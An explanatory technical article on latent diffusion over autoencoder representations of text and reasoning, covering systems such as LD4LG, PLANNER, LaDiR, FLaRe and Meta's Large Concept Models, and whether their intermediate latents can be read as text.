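# Latent diffusion over autoencoder representations of text and reasoning

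## What is latent diffusion for text, and why do its intermediate states not line up with tokens?

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write text one token at a time, predicting each token from all the ones before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. These models usually reason by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary text, before the answer. This is slow, because every token requires another pass through the network. A bad early step also stays in the text. But because the reasoning is written in words, people can read it to check it.

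Latent diffusion for text combines an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, with a diffusion model, the kind of generator best known from image synthesis. The first half of the autoencoder compresses a piece of text into a small set of continuous vectors. The diffusion model learns to produce new vectors like these from random noise, and the second half of the autoencoder turns them back into text. In *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation*, Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2022) built an early system, LD4LG, for stories, summaries and translation. PLANNER followed in 2023 with longer passages. Newer systems use the same approach for reasoning. In *LaDiR*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to generate vectors that represent reasoning steps and then to write the answer from them.

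*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026), which introduces the system FLaRe, describes a model that takes a question q, produces some reasoning r, and then gives an answer that depends on both. The reasoning r is a sequence of tokens in an ordinary chain of thought and a set of vectors in latent reasoning. The model doesn't have to put those vectors into words, so anyone who wants to read how it reached its answer needs another way to turn them into text.

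### Squeezing text into a few vectors

An autoencoder has an encoder, which maps a text to vectors, and a decoder, which maps the vectors back to text. The set of vectors is called the latent, and each vector is a slot. A latent with M slots of d numbers each is an M × d table. In recent systems, both the encoder and the decoder are language models. FLaRe's encoder reads a chain of thought followed by M learned placeholder symbols, and the slots come from its final internal states at those placeholders. The decoder then generates the text from the slots, token by token. Reconstruction measures how exactly this output matches the original text.

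A plain autoencoder can reconstruct text almost perfectly and still have a latent space that is poorly suited to diffusion. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) interpolated between the latents of two sentences, one about going to the store for groceries and one about horses being a favourite animal, and decoded the points in between. One point decoded to "horses are to buy any groceries". The encoder had given each sentence its own isolated spot, and the space between the spots decoded to nonsense, so a generator that slightly misses its target would produce nonsense too. *DiLaDiff* (2026) describes a similar problem in current models, where training for reconstruction alone pushes latents apart until the space is too sparse for a generative model to learn.

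The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), replaces each spot with a small cloud. For every number in the latent, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Training then draws the actual value at random, z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1). The decoder therefore gets practice with near misses. If reconstruction were the only goal, the encoder would shrink σ to almost nothing and return to isolated points, so the loss has a second term:

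loss = E[−log p(x | z)] + β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first part, the reconstruction term, is large when the decoder assigns a low probability to the original text x, given the latent z. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from a standard Gaussian, and β sets its weight. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) gives the exact contribution of each number in the latent as ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL divergence, and if it has those values for every text, it carries no information about any of them. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8. The KL term in effect penalizes the latent for holding information about the text.

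The original VAE has β = 1, while LaDiR and FLaRe set it to 0.00001, which makes the KL penalty very small. LaDiR's latent for a single sentence has 2,048 numbers. If each number added 3.8 to the KL term, the total would be about 7,800, and multiplying by β would reduce it to 0.08. By comparison, assigning a probability of only 50% to one correct token adds 0.69 to the reconstruction term.

The KL weight, β, is this low because raising it damages reconstruction before it improves generation, as Ouali and colleagues found. But so low a weight leaves the autoencoder hardly variational. In *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018), a text VAE with a constant KL weight of 0.001, a hundred times the weight in LaDiR, already behaved much like a plain autoencoder. That was a different model, and such weights probably don't carry over exactly, but it is clear enough that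 lowering the weight makes a VAE more like a plain autoencoder. Both LaDiR and FLaRe therefore smooth the latent space by corrupting the encoder's input and adding noise to the latents during training.

### When the decoder ignores the latent

A low β also helps prevent posterior collapse, an older problem with text VAEs. When Bowman and colleagues trained text VAEs in the straightforward way, nearly every run ended with the KL term at zero. The encoder gave every sentence the same distribution over latents, and the decoder ignored the latent.

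The latent can end up empty because an autoregressive decoder predicts each token from both the latent and the earlier tokens, and the earlier tokens often provide most of the information it needs. Early in training the latent is mostly noise, so the decoder improves fastest by relying on the preceding words. The encoder then receives almost no training signal, and the KL penalty removes what little information the latent still holds. The loss itself also contributes to the problem. Kim and colleagues explain that if a decoder is powerful enough to model the text by itself, the standard loss is optimal when the latent is empty.

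Bowman and colleagues tried two remedies. They started the KL weight at zero and raised it gradually, and they hid some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, the KL term still settled at about 2 out of a total loss of 101. In an extreme version where the decoder saw no preceding words, the KL term rose to 15 out of 125, so the latent carried more information when the decoder could do less on its own.

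Holding β near zero is like stopping that schedule close to its start, where storing information in the latent is barely penalized. The current reasoning models do not suffer from full collapse. The autoencoder that Ouali and colleagues chose reconstructs 99.1% of unseen chains of thought exactly, in a terse symbolic form, from eight slots alone, which would be impossible if the decoder ignored its latent. The milder worry still applies. A decoder that is a strong language model can write plausible text with very little help, so fluent output is not evidence that the latent contained what the text says.

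### From noise to a latent

The trained autoencoder turns each training text into a clean latent, z_0. The diffusion model learns to generate similar latents by removing noise that has been mixed into the clean ones. To generate a new latent, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each denoising step. LD4LG takes 250 of these steps. Words are discrete, so there is no natural way to fade one gradually into Gaussian noise. Lovelace and colleagues argue that latent diffusion still suits text because the autoencoder converts between words and latents, which leaves the diffusion model a continuous space to work in.

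LaDiR and FLaRe use a version called flow matching, which joins noise and clean latent by a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) · z_0 + t · ε

At t = 1 this is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the clean latent. (FLaRe's paper numbers time the other way round.) Along the line z_t changes at a constant rate, the velocity ε − z_0. A network u receives the noisy latent, the time t and, in a reasoning model, the question, and training minimises the squared error of its guess at that velocity:

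loss = E ‖ u(z_t, t) − (ε − z_0) ‖²

where the average runs over training texts, noise draws and times. Generation starts from a random draw at t = 1 and repeats one update until t reaches 0:

z_(t−Δt) = z_t − Δt · u(z_t, t)

Kang and colleagues compared training targets on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a given number by arithmetic. Their model solved 73.5% of problems when trained with flow matching and 62.0% with the best of the other targets they tried.

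To follow one update by hand, suppose the clean latent has just two numbers, (2, −1), and the noise draw is (−1, 1). At t = 0.6 the mixture is 0.4 · (2, −1) + 0.6 · (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2). The true velocity is (−1, 1) − (2, −1) = (−3, 2). With a perfect prediction of this velocity, a step of Δt = 0.1 gives (0.2, 0.2) − 0.1 · (−3, 2) = (0.5, 0), which is exactly the mixture at t = 0.5.

A real network gets only (0.2, 0.2), the time and the question, not the clean latent. Several clean latents could have produced that same mixture, and training with squared error pushes the network's prediction towards the average over all of them. Suppose it outputs (−2.8, 1.9). The latent then moves to (0.48, 0.01), slightly off the line, and the network makes a new prediction from there at the next step.

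The same prediction, u, also gives an estimate of the clean latent in one step. Subtracting t · u from the current latent gives (0.2, 0.2) − 0.6 · (−2.8, 1.9) = (1.88, −0.94). Partway through denoising, we can therefore decode either the noisy latent or this estimate. Early on, while many clean latents are still possible, the estimate is a blend of them. A blend of the latents for two sound arguments may not decode to an argument, as the horses and groceries example suggests.

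One more piece of the sampler matters for reasoning, because it controls how strongly the question steers the result. In classifier-free guidance, training hides the condition (the question, say, or the article to summarise) about one time in ten. LD4LG and FLaRe swap in a learned blank, and *TextLDM* (2026), a recent text generator that also uses flow matching, puts zeros in place of the preceding text. The network thus learns to predict both with and without the condition, and each sampling step combines the two predictions:

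u_guided = w · u(with question) + (1 − w) · u(without question)

With w = 1 this is the ordinary prediction, and values above 1 exaggerate the difference the question makes. Lovelace and colleagues used w = 2 for tasks such as summarisation, while LaDiR and FLaRe set w to 4. If the velocity is (−3, 2) with the question and (−2, 2) without it, then w = 4 gives (−6, 2). The first number goes well beyond either prediction, while the second stays at 2 because the question doesn't affect it.

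### What passes from one step to the next

If a diffusion language model is stopped partway through generation, how much a person can read from its current state depends on the design. Masked diffusion, which according to *CRoCoDiL* (2026) is now the leading kind of diffusion model for language, is the easiest to read because its state is a token sequence with some positions still blank. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) describes generation as starting from a fully masked sequence and filling in tokens in parallel, using context from both sides. Halfway through, the state might be "Ben has ___ apples and eats ___". In the standard form, described in *CANDI* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2025), a filled position keeps its token and all the blanks are identical. A person can therefore read everything that passes from one step to the next. If the network gave some probability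 to "five" for the first gap but didn't write it, that probability isn't carried forward.

Token-embedding diffusion adds noise to the words but keeps their positions. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffusion-LM, which gives each word its own vector, adds and removes noise on those vectors, and finally rounds by picking the most probable word at each position. A vector can lie between "five" and "six", so the state holds more than a string of words, but it still lines up with one. The third vector corresponds to the third word at every noise level, and a reader can round at any step. Li and colleagues also rounded during generation, replacing each predicted vector with that of its nearest word, because the predicted vectors otherwise failed to settle on a single word.

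Early readings of this kind are poor, however. Pynadath and colleagues calculated the effect of Gaussian noise when the vocabulary is large. When there is enough noise that the best match at half the positions is a wrong token, the right token still outranks 99% of the alternatives. Choosing the nearest word therefore fails long before the noise has removed the information about the right token.

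A compressed latent has no separate vector for each word that could be rounded to a token. Pynadath and colleagues explain that in embedding diffusion, vector i depends only on token i, whereas in latent diffusion, each position of the decoded text depends on the whole latent. They consider this an advantage because the decoder can use information from the entire latent to recover each word, so noise cannot erase individual words. But because this information is spread out, the latent cannot be read without the decoder.

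LaDiR splits a chain of thought into sentences and represents each sentence as a block, a group of slots that stands for one reasoning step. Kang and colleagues report that a block has 4 slots and represents 22 text tokens on average. If the slots shared the sentence evenly, each would hold five or six tokens, so no slot would correspond to a single word. The same would be true with the 6 slots mentioned in their description of the maths experiments.

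Nothing in the training assigns particular parts of the sentence to particular slots. The encoder can use the whole sentence when it fills the slots, the decoder conditions on the whole block, and the reconstruction term scores only the output text. One slot might hold the arithmetic and another the names, or all four might hold a bit of everything. The loss doesn't favor either arrangement, so two autoencoders trained from different random starts could well divide the information differently. The order of the slots doesn't indicate what each one holds either, because the diffusion model denoises a whole block at once and every slot can draw on every other.

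Slots also have no table for looking up the words they represent. An embedding model has one vector per word, so any vector can be matched to the nearest word. The only way to turn a latent into words is to run the decoder, which is itself a language model (three billion parameters in FLaRe) trained on the output of one particular encoder. Anyone reading a latent therefore has to trust the decoder's output.

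Calling the latent "compressed" can mislead here too. It has only four slots, but each holds 512 numbers, for a total of 2,048. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's (50,257 tokens), specifying any 22 tokens takes about 343 bits, so a latent that reliably stored one bit per number would have room for the sentence about six times over. The latent may not use that extra room, and the noise added in training makes fine detail harder to store. Still, an exact reconstruction doesn't show that the latent contains only the sentence.

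Whether the vectors are readable has no single answer. The first question is how much of a finished latent the decoder recovers, and what it leaves out or adds. The second is when, between pure noise and the clean latent, the decoder's text starts to be meaningful. The third and hardest is whether the model's answer depends on what that text says. In LaDiR and FLaRe, the decoder is not part of ordinary use. Another part of the model, which might be called the answer reader, writes the answer directly from the question and the latent. The decoder's text could therefore be clear, correct and stable without being what the answer depends on.

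## How do LD4LG and PLANNER turn text into latents and back?

LD4LG and PLANNER were designed to generate stories, news summaries and hotel reviews, not reasoning, and both later scored poorly on mathematics. But the newer reasoning models keep their basic layout, and the PLANNER paper describes the properties a latent space must have before a diffusion model can use it.

### Compressing a story into 32 slots

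Lovelace and colleagues started from BART and FLAN-T5, two pretrained models that each have an encoder for reading text and a decoder for writing it. Except for translation, they kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a small add-on between the encoder and decoder.

For a text of L tokens, the frozen encoder outputs L vectors of 768 numbers. A text of 64 tokens, the longest used outside translation, gives 49,152 numbers. This is awkward for diffusion, which has to start from a block of noise, because the size of that block depends on the length of a text that doesn't exist yet.

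The first half of the add-on solves this with a Perceiver Resampler, a design from a model for images and text. It has 32 learned query vectors. Each of its three layers updates every query by adding a weighted average of the encoder's vectors and all the queries, with more weight on the vectors that match that query best. The output is always 32 vectors, however long the story is. A final projection reduces each vector from 768 numbers to 64, so the latent is a 32 × 64 table of 2,048 numbers, 24 times fewer than the encoder can produce.

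The second half of the add-on, the reconstruction network, expands each slot back to 768 numbers, adds a learned vector for the slot's position, and passes all 32 slots through another three layers. The frozen decoder attends to their output as it generates the text token by token. Training uses only the reconstruction loss, with no KL penalty, so LD4LG's autoencoder isn't variational.

LD4LG's autoencoder reconstructs short texts very well. On unseen stories from ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories, it scored 97.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100. BART without the compression scored 97.5. Halving the size of each slot lowered the score to 92.4, while doubling the number of slots raised it only to 97.7.

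### Generating a latent and writing it out

The diffusion model in LD4LG mixes noise into the clean latent along a curve instead of the straight line that LaDiR and FLaRe use:

z_t = cos(πt/2) · z_0 + sin(πt/2) · ε

With BART, the add-on also rescales every slot so that the squares of its 64 numbers sum to 64. The squares of 64 draws from a standard Gaussian have the same sum on average, so latent and noise have the same scale. Since cos² and sin² add up to 1, the squares in a noisy slot also sum to 64 on average at every t. With linear interpolation between latent and noise, that average would drop to 32 halfway. LD4LG omits this norm constraint for FLAN-T5, where it made the results slightly worse.

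The denoiser is a 12-layer transformer. At each step it receives the noisy latent, the time and its own estimate of the clean latent from the step before. This last input, called self-conditioning, means that more than the noisy latent passes from one step to the next. It also matters a lot for quality. Without it, the text's perplexity on ROCStories rose from 30.6 to 79.3. (Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another language model, here GPT-2, to predict. A value of 30 is like choosing among 30 equally likely tokens each time.)

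For summaries, the denoiser also attends to the article. The decoder receives only the finished latent, so every fact that a summary takes from its article must be encoded in the latent's 2,048 numbers.

After 250 denoising steps, LD4LG's decoder writes the text with beam search, which keeps the four most probable partial texts at each point and extends them. Two other rules make repeated words less likely and prevent any sequence of three tokens from appearing twice. Some of the tidiness of LD4LG's output therefore comes from the decoding rules.

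Compressing BART's vectors improved both generation and speed. When Lovelace and colleagues trained a diffusion model directly on the uncompressed vectors, it produced worse stories than LD4LG, which matched that model's best result in about a quarter of the time.

### How good the text was, and how much of it was copied

Lovelace and colleagues evaluated open-ended writing mainly with MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones and gives a score between 0 and 1. They also measured memorization, the share of four-word sequences in the output that occur in the training data. The baselines were Diffusion-LM, with 2,000 denoising steps, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium.

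| | MAUVE, ROCStories | MAUVE, AG News | Memorization, ROCStories | Memorization, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | .951 | .951 | .362 | .385 |
| LD4LG with BART | .716 | .866 | .441 | .293 |
| LD4LG with FLAN-T5 | .481 | .859 | .387 | .221 |
| Diffusion-LM | .043 | .012 | .434 | .086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | .788 | .820 | .688 | .829 |

LD4LG does far better than Diffusion-LM, but not necessarily because it uses latents instead of word vectors. LD4LG also builds on a pretrained language model, while Diffusion-LM learns its word vectors from scratch and replaces rare words with a placeholder. Diffusion-LM's news samples consist largely of these placeholders. GPT-2, a more useful comparison, did better than LD4LG on stories and slightly worse on news.

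GPT-2 also copied far more of its training data than LD4LG did. On AG News, a set of short news descriptions, 83% of GPT-2's four-word runs also appeared in the training data, compared with 29% for LD4LG with BART. The figure for real news that neither model had seen was 39%, because common phrases recur. Scoring lower than real text is not obviously good. Diffusion-LM has the lowest score in the table because its output is barely language, and LD4LG's news had a perplexity of 101, compared with 44 for real news.

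Extra denoising steps made LD4LG's stories more fluent but raised memorization from .337 at 50 steps to .481 at 1,000. So LD4LG memorizes less than GPT-2 partly because its text is less fluent, but that probably isn't the only reason. At 1,000 steps, its stories had a perplexity of 26, not far from GPT-2's 20, and GPT-2's memorization never fell below .637 at any sampling setting that Lovelace and colleagues tried.

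A typical failure is a news item that begins "Real Madrid moved to the top of the Bayern Munich's Premier League standings". The grammar is nearly right, but the claim makes no sense. Ordinary reconstruction errors can't explain much of this, since the autoencoder scored 98.8 on real AG News text. We can't tell from the text alone whether the diffusion model produced a latent with muddled content or one unlike anything the encoder makes, which the decoder then turned into the nearest fluent sentence.

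Summaries are a stricter test because there is a right answer. On XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, LD4LG with FLAN-T5 reached a ROUGE-L of 31.9. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. DiffuSeq, a diffusion model over word vectors, scored 14.1 with 2,000 steps, and its summaries were incoherent. For both scores, the model generated five summaries of each article, and the one most like the other four was kept. With only one summary per article, LD4LG scored 31.2.

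FLAN-T5 fine-tuned in the usual way, with beam search and no diffusion, scored 32.3. Generating through a latent therefore lowered the score very little, but it didn't improve the summaries either. When Lovelace and colleagues used the reference summary to pick the best of the five candidates, the score rose to 37.2, so the candidates often included good summaries that the selection method didn't pick.

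### From sentences to paragraphs

Autoregressive models that always choose the most probable continuation tend to fall into repetitive loops, and the loops get worse in longer text. To address this, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *PLANNER*, used diffusion to settle the content of a whole paragraph before writing any of it.

PLANNER's encoder starts from BERT-large and reads up to 512 tokens. The latent is the first 16 vectors in the encoder's last layer, each with 1,024 numbers. Training pushes information about the whole paragraph into these vectors, without a separate compression network. Taking the last 16 vectors, or 16 spread evenly over the text, worked about equally well.

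The decoder is initialized from GPT-2 Medium. It takes the 16 slots as its first inputs, in place of word vectors, and then writes the paragraph from left to right. PLANNER's autoencoder is a VAE, unlike LD4LG's, and its KL weight is 0.000005, half the weight in LaDiR and FLaRe. During training, random tokens replace 30% of the encoder's input tokens, and the decoder still has to produce the original text.

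At full length, PLANNER and LD4LG both use 32 numbers per token, but PLANNER divides them into fewer, larger slots. It has one slot for every 32 tokens, while LD4LG has one for every two, and each PLANNER slot is 16 times as large. In total, PLANNER uses 16,384 numbers for 512 tokens and LD4LG uses 2,048 for 64.

Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder and trained a 28-layer diffusion transformer on the encoder's means. It predicts the clean latent directly instead of a velocity. Another encoder, initialized from T5-large, reads the prompt or article and passes its vectors to the diffusion model, so here too the decoder never sees the prompt. Generation takes 30 steps. LD4LG's sampler adds fresh noise at every step, but PLANNER uses DDIM, a sampler that can run without adding any. The decoder then uses greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. Apart from the prompt,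 any difference between two outputs comes from the initial noise.

### Three tests of a latent space

Zhang and colleagues name three properties a latent space should have for a diffusion model to work in it, and they give a measure for each.

*Conversion error* is the information lost when a text is encoded into latents and decoded back. PLANNER measures it with BLEU_clean, the BLEU score between the original text and its reconstruction.

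*Local smoothness* means that a small change in the text changes the latent only slightly, and vice versa. BLEU_robust measures this by replacing 30% of the input tokens with random ones, encoding and decoding the corrupted text, and comparing the result with the original.

*Distributional smoothness* concerns the latent space as a whole. If the latents form separate clumps with sharp edges, a diffusion model has trouble learning where they are. To measure smoothness, Zhang and colleagues average the latents of two random texts, decode the result and compute the decoded text's perplexity under GPT-2. They call this perplexity PPL_int, and lower is better.

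On hotel reviews, PLANNER's 16 slots gave a BLEU_clean of 79.6 and a BLEU_robust of 43.2. The scores were 57.9 and 30.7 with 8 slots, and 82.3 and 45.1 with 32. Across datasets, PLANNER's BLEU_clean was between 77 and 87 on texts of hundreds of words, well below LD4LG's 97.6 on much shorter texts.

The random replacements contribute more to the losses than limited capacity does. Doubling the number of slots barely helped, so capacity is probably not the main cause. As the share of replacements rises, BLEU_clean gets worse while BLEU_robust and PPL_int improve. An encoder that learns to correct for wrong words also learns to treat unusual details as possible mistakes, and real reviews contain many such details.

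To choose a noise level without training a new diffusion model each time, Zhang and colleagues combined the three measures:

score = 0.5 · BLEU_clean + 0.8 · BLEU_robust − 0.3 · PPL_int

They found that this score correlated with the quality of the final generated text, at least until the share of random tokens became too high. They used 30% random tokens for most datasets and 50% for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The score weights BLEU_robust 1.6 times as heavily as BLEU_clean. The latent space that works best for generation isn't the one that preserves the text most exactly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to read latents.

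The KL weight, β, is the other setting that should trade exactness for smoothness. PLANNER keeps it fixed, but Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, varied it in the autoencoder of their system, Cosmos. With β at zero, stories generated from its latents had a MAUVE score of .767. The score was .765 at 0.01, .658 at 0.1 and .011 at 1. Perplexity improved slightly at 0.01, from 33.6 to 32.6, but rose to 677 at 1. They dropped the KL term. Because their autoencoder already trained on corrupted inputs, these results suggest that noise can provide most of the smoothing, but they don't show that a KL penalty is useless in general.

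Both smoothness measures have gaps. BLEU_robust is measured by corrupting the input text, not the latent, so it doesn't directly test how well the decoder handles slight errors in a latent produced by diffusion. PPL_int rewards fluency regardless of content, so a decoder that ignored the latent and always wrote the same fluent sentence would score very well on it, though its BLEU_clean would be low.

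Decoded text can be fluent and still misrepresent the texts it came from. One of PLANNER's examples blends a happy review of a beach resort with a complaint about a hotel room that smelled of mildew. Partway between the two, the decoder produces the claim that the beach "was very old and smelled like mildew, and damp". This is much better English than the sentence about horses and groceries that Bowman and colleagues got from an ordinary autoencoder, but neither reviewer said it.

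### Less repetition and more variety

Zhang and colleagues gave each system the first two sentences of a hotel review and had it write the rest. They measured repetition with Rep-4, the share of four-token runs in a text that repeat an earlier one. If a text has 100 four-token runs and 90 are distinct, Rep-4 is 10%.

A fine-tuned GPT-2 Large reached 86.6% with beam search. Sampling, which picks each token partly at random, lowered this to 4.5%. Diffusion-LM also scored 4.5%, while PLANNER scored 1.6% and human reviewers 1.5%. The pattern was the same on general web text, with 79.5% for beam search, 7.0% for sampling, 1.7% for PLANNER and 1.1% for people.

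LD4LG forbids repeated three-token sequences, but PLANNER uses plain greedy decoding, which normally produces loops, so something in the latent must be preventing them. A baseline with the same kinds of encoder and decoder but no diffusion had a Rep-4 of 3.3% with sampling, even though its reviews were little more than half as long, which should have made repetition less likely.

Given a prompt that was little more than "Horrible hotel" repeated three times, GPT-2 kept repeating "awful hotel" even when sampling. The PLANNER team at Apple attributes this to errors that accumulate as the model builds on its own output. PLANNER's decoder never sees the prompt, so it can't pick up the repetition from there. Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompt 512 times. With greedy decoding, all of GPT-2's continuations began "The hotel was", while PLANNER's most common three-word opening made up about 1%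 of its outputs. PLANNER's decoder is also deterministic, so all of that variety came from the latents.

By other measures, PLANNER's text was more varied than that of GPT-2 with sampling, but not always more varied than that of the other baselines. The benefit was smaller for summaries, where the output is more constrained. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, PLANNER's Rep-4 was 5.3%, compared with 6.7% for T5 with beam search and 3.5% for T5 with sampling. Its ROUGE-L was 30.4, compared with 34.5 for T5 with beam search.

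Human judges compared PLANNER's hotel reviews with GPT-2's and with real ones, using 300 pairs for each comparison and three judges per pair. They preferred PLANNER to GPT-2 for relevance by 48% to 43%, for informativeness by 55% to 39% and for sounding human by 52% to 40%, with the rest ties. They preferred real reviews to PLANNER's on all three measures, by the widest margin on informativeness (54% to 38%).

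PLANNER plans in a latent space, but it was slower than the autoregressive GPT-2 when GPT-2 processed texts of similar length together. PLANNER took 378 seconds for 256 reviews, including 295 seconds for diffusion, while GPT-2 took 338 seconds.

### The text changes during denoising

Zhang and colleagues also ran the decoder at successive denoising steps and printed the results for one hotel review and one news summary. The article behind the summary reports an arrest after several shootings. According to the article, the suspect's car matched one in surveillance footage, and a gun in the car matched evidence from the shootings. The decoded summaries dealt with this evidence as follows:

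| Time t | Part of the decoded summary |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | "Police in a car, police in a vehicle, police say." |
| 0.80 | "Officers in a car matching the vehicle found in surveillance footage" |
| 0.40 | "A car matched surveillance images found in surveillance footage." |
| 0.30 | "A gun in the car matched surveillance images found in surveillance footage." |
| 0.10 | "A gun in the car matched forensic identification found in surveillance footage" |
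| 0.05 | "A gun in the car matched forensic DNA found in surveillance footage" |

The topic is there almost from the start and the details come later, a progression that Zhang and colleagues describe as coarse to fine. They also point out that most hallucinations appear late, as the model adds detail. Their example is the "forensic DNA" in the last two steps, which the article doesn't mention.

But the mistake seems to start earlier. At t = 0.40, the summary correctly links the car to the footage. By t = 0.30, it links the gun to the footage, which the article doesn't do, and the later steps build on that error. The suspect's name also changes, from wrong at t = 0.70 to right at 0.50, wrong at 0.35 and right again at 0.25.

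From t = 0.40 to t = 0.20, the hotel review praises "the Bahia", apparently the name of the hotel. At t = 0.10, Bahia is the bartender. The final text, at t = 0, still praises the bartender but no longer includes the name or the two pools that had been in the text since t = 0.60. We can't tell from two examples how common such reversals are, but they show that the final text can disagree with a readable intermediate one.

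### What the latent contributes and what the decoder adds

In PLANNER, Zhang and colleagues use a diffusion model to plan the meaning of the whole paragraph and a decoder only to translate that meaning into words. The order of operations enforces part of this division, because decoding starts only after diffusion ends. *Latent-Augmented Discrete Diffusion Models (2025)*, which proposes a system where latents and tokens can develop together, notes that LD4LG depends on a decoder to map the final latent to text. PLANNER works in the same order, so the diffusion model can't revise its plan if the decoder produces a badly worded sentence.

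Two sample reviews provide some direct evidence that the planner controls the content. PLANNER generated them from the same starting noise but with different sentiment labels, and they cover largely the same topics. Both describe a low-priced La Quinta near a freeway and mention the bed sheets, the air conditioning and the free drinks, but one complains about the noise while the other praises the soundproofing. The decoder never receives the sentiment label, so the latent must have carried both the reviews' shared content and their differences.

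But the decoder also chooses some of the words itself. When Zhang and colleagues let it sample tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, perplexity on hotel reviews rose from 47 to 72, overlap with the real continuations fell, and they saw more hallucinations. Sampling would have made little difference if the latent had determined every word, because the decoder would have been nearly certain of each one.

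Even with greedy decoding, the reconstructed text can differ from the original. In one example, "36 hours at mandalay" became "36 hours at the airport", and a blinking message light became a phone that "rang and rang". Zhang and colleagues say that most mismatched words keep a similar meaning, apart from some swapped names. In generated summaries, PLANNER gave one murder victim the wrong name and placed an accident in "Worsley Park" instead of Wetherill Park. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that names and digits are a particular weakness, and that the errors may come from the generated latent or from the decoder's conversion of it into text. Such errors matter more in news than in hotel reviews, and a wrong digit would make a calculation incorrect.

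In their Cosmos paper, Meshchaninov and colleagues argue that LD4LG and PLANNER rely so heavily on strong autoregressive decoders that it is hard to tell how well the latent diffusion works by itself. The finished text might score well because the latent holds enough detail for even a modest decoder, or because a good decoder fills in what a vague latent leaves out.

The objection is weakest for facts in a summary. LD4LG's decoder isn't given the article, so when it writes that Coventry City held talks with Rugby Borough Council about a stadium, those names almost certainly came through the latent. The objection is also fairly weak for PLANNER's variety, which can only come from the noise. It is strong for fluency, because a pretrained decoder needs little help from the latent to write fluently. It is also strong for the small plausible details that make a review sound real. The latent may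 have specified a bartender, or it may have specified only praise for the staff and GPT-2 added the rest.

PLANNER's test with damaged input shows how hard the two are to separate. In the original review, the writer was in New York alone, to watch friends in the Olympic marathon trials. After random tokens replaced 30% of the text, the decoder produced a review in which the writer was there "with my husband and some friends staying in the hudson hotel". The wording doesn't reveal that the husband and the hotel are invented. The decoder may have added them to fill a gap. But the encoder also trains on damaged text, so it may have already added them to the latent, in which case the decoder translated the latent correctly.

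Cosmos, by Meshchaninov and colleagues, uses a decoder that predicts all the tokens at once, without conditioning on words it has already generated. It still produces good stories from 16 slots, so latent diffusion for text doesn't need a decoder like GPT-2. But Cosmos also trains its latents differently, so its results don't show how much BART and GPT-2 contributed to LD4LG and PLANNER. A more direct test would keep the latents of LD4LG or PLANNER fixed and train a much weaker decoder on them. Any detail that the weaker decoder could also recover would have to be in the latents.

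## How have later models changed what the latent holds?

In LD4LG and PLANNER, one latent represents a whole passage, and each team trained a decoder for its own latents. Among later models, Meta's gives each sentence its own latent and reuses a decoder from a translation project. Another uses its latent only to steer an ordinary language model, and some recent ones have returned to one vector per token. These choices determine whether anyone can read a latent without the surrounding text, and how much of the decoded text comes from the latent.

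### One vector for each sentence

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models trained at Meta that write one sentence at a time. The paper calls each sentence a "concept", and its latent has one slot. The latents come from SONAR, an existing Meta autoencoder. SONAR's encoder compresses a sentence into a single vector, and its decoder reconstructs the sentence from that vector alone, in any of 200 languages. SONAR was trained to translate sentences and to repair damaged ones, which favours meaning over exact wording.

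Barrault and colleagues froze SONAR's encoder and decoder and trained only the Large Concept Model (LCM), which generates new vectors. The decoder doesn't need the preceding text, and it can write the same vector out in another language. Although the LCM was trained only on English, it summarised Vietnamese news in Vietnamese with a ROUGE-L of 30.4. Across six languages that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B officially supports, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama 19.7. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu et al.) later extended the LCM to images and video with the same diffusion objective.

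Two versions of the LCM use diffusion to turn noise into the vector of the next sentence, given the vectors of the sentences before it. The One-Tower version is a single 32-layer transformer that processes the context and the noisy vector together. During training, clean and noisy vectors alternate in its input, and each noisy vector can attend only to the clean vectors of earlier sentences. One pass therefore trains the model on every sentence of a document.

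The Two-Tower version encodes the earlier sentences with a five-layer network, and a separate 13-layer denoiser uses the result at each of 40 denoising steps. The two versions, with about 1.6 billion parameters each, performed similarly. After fine-tuning on stories, One-Tower scored 33.4 on ROUGE-L and Two-Tower scored 33.6, while an ordinary language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the same training data scored 34.9.

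A simpler baseline shows why the LCM needs diffusion. It predicts the next vector directly and is trained to minimise the squared distance to the true one. On everyday stories, its predictions were closer to the true vectors than One-Tower's (a distance of 0.177 compared with 0.236). But when both models wrote whole stories, the baseline scored 0.48 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1, and One-Tower scored 0.97. Training with squared error again favours an average of the possible next sentences, while diffusion can produce any one of them, depending on the starting noise.

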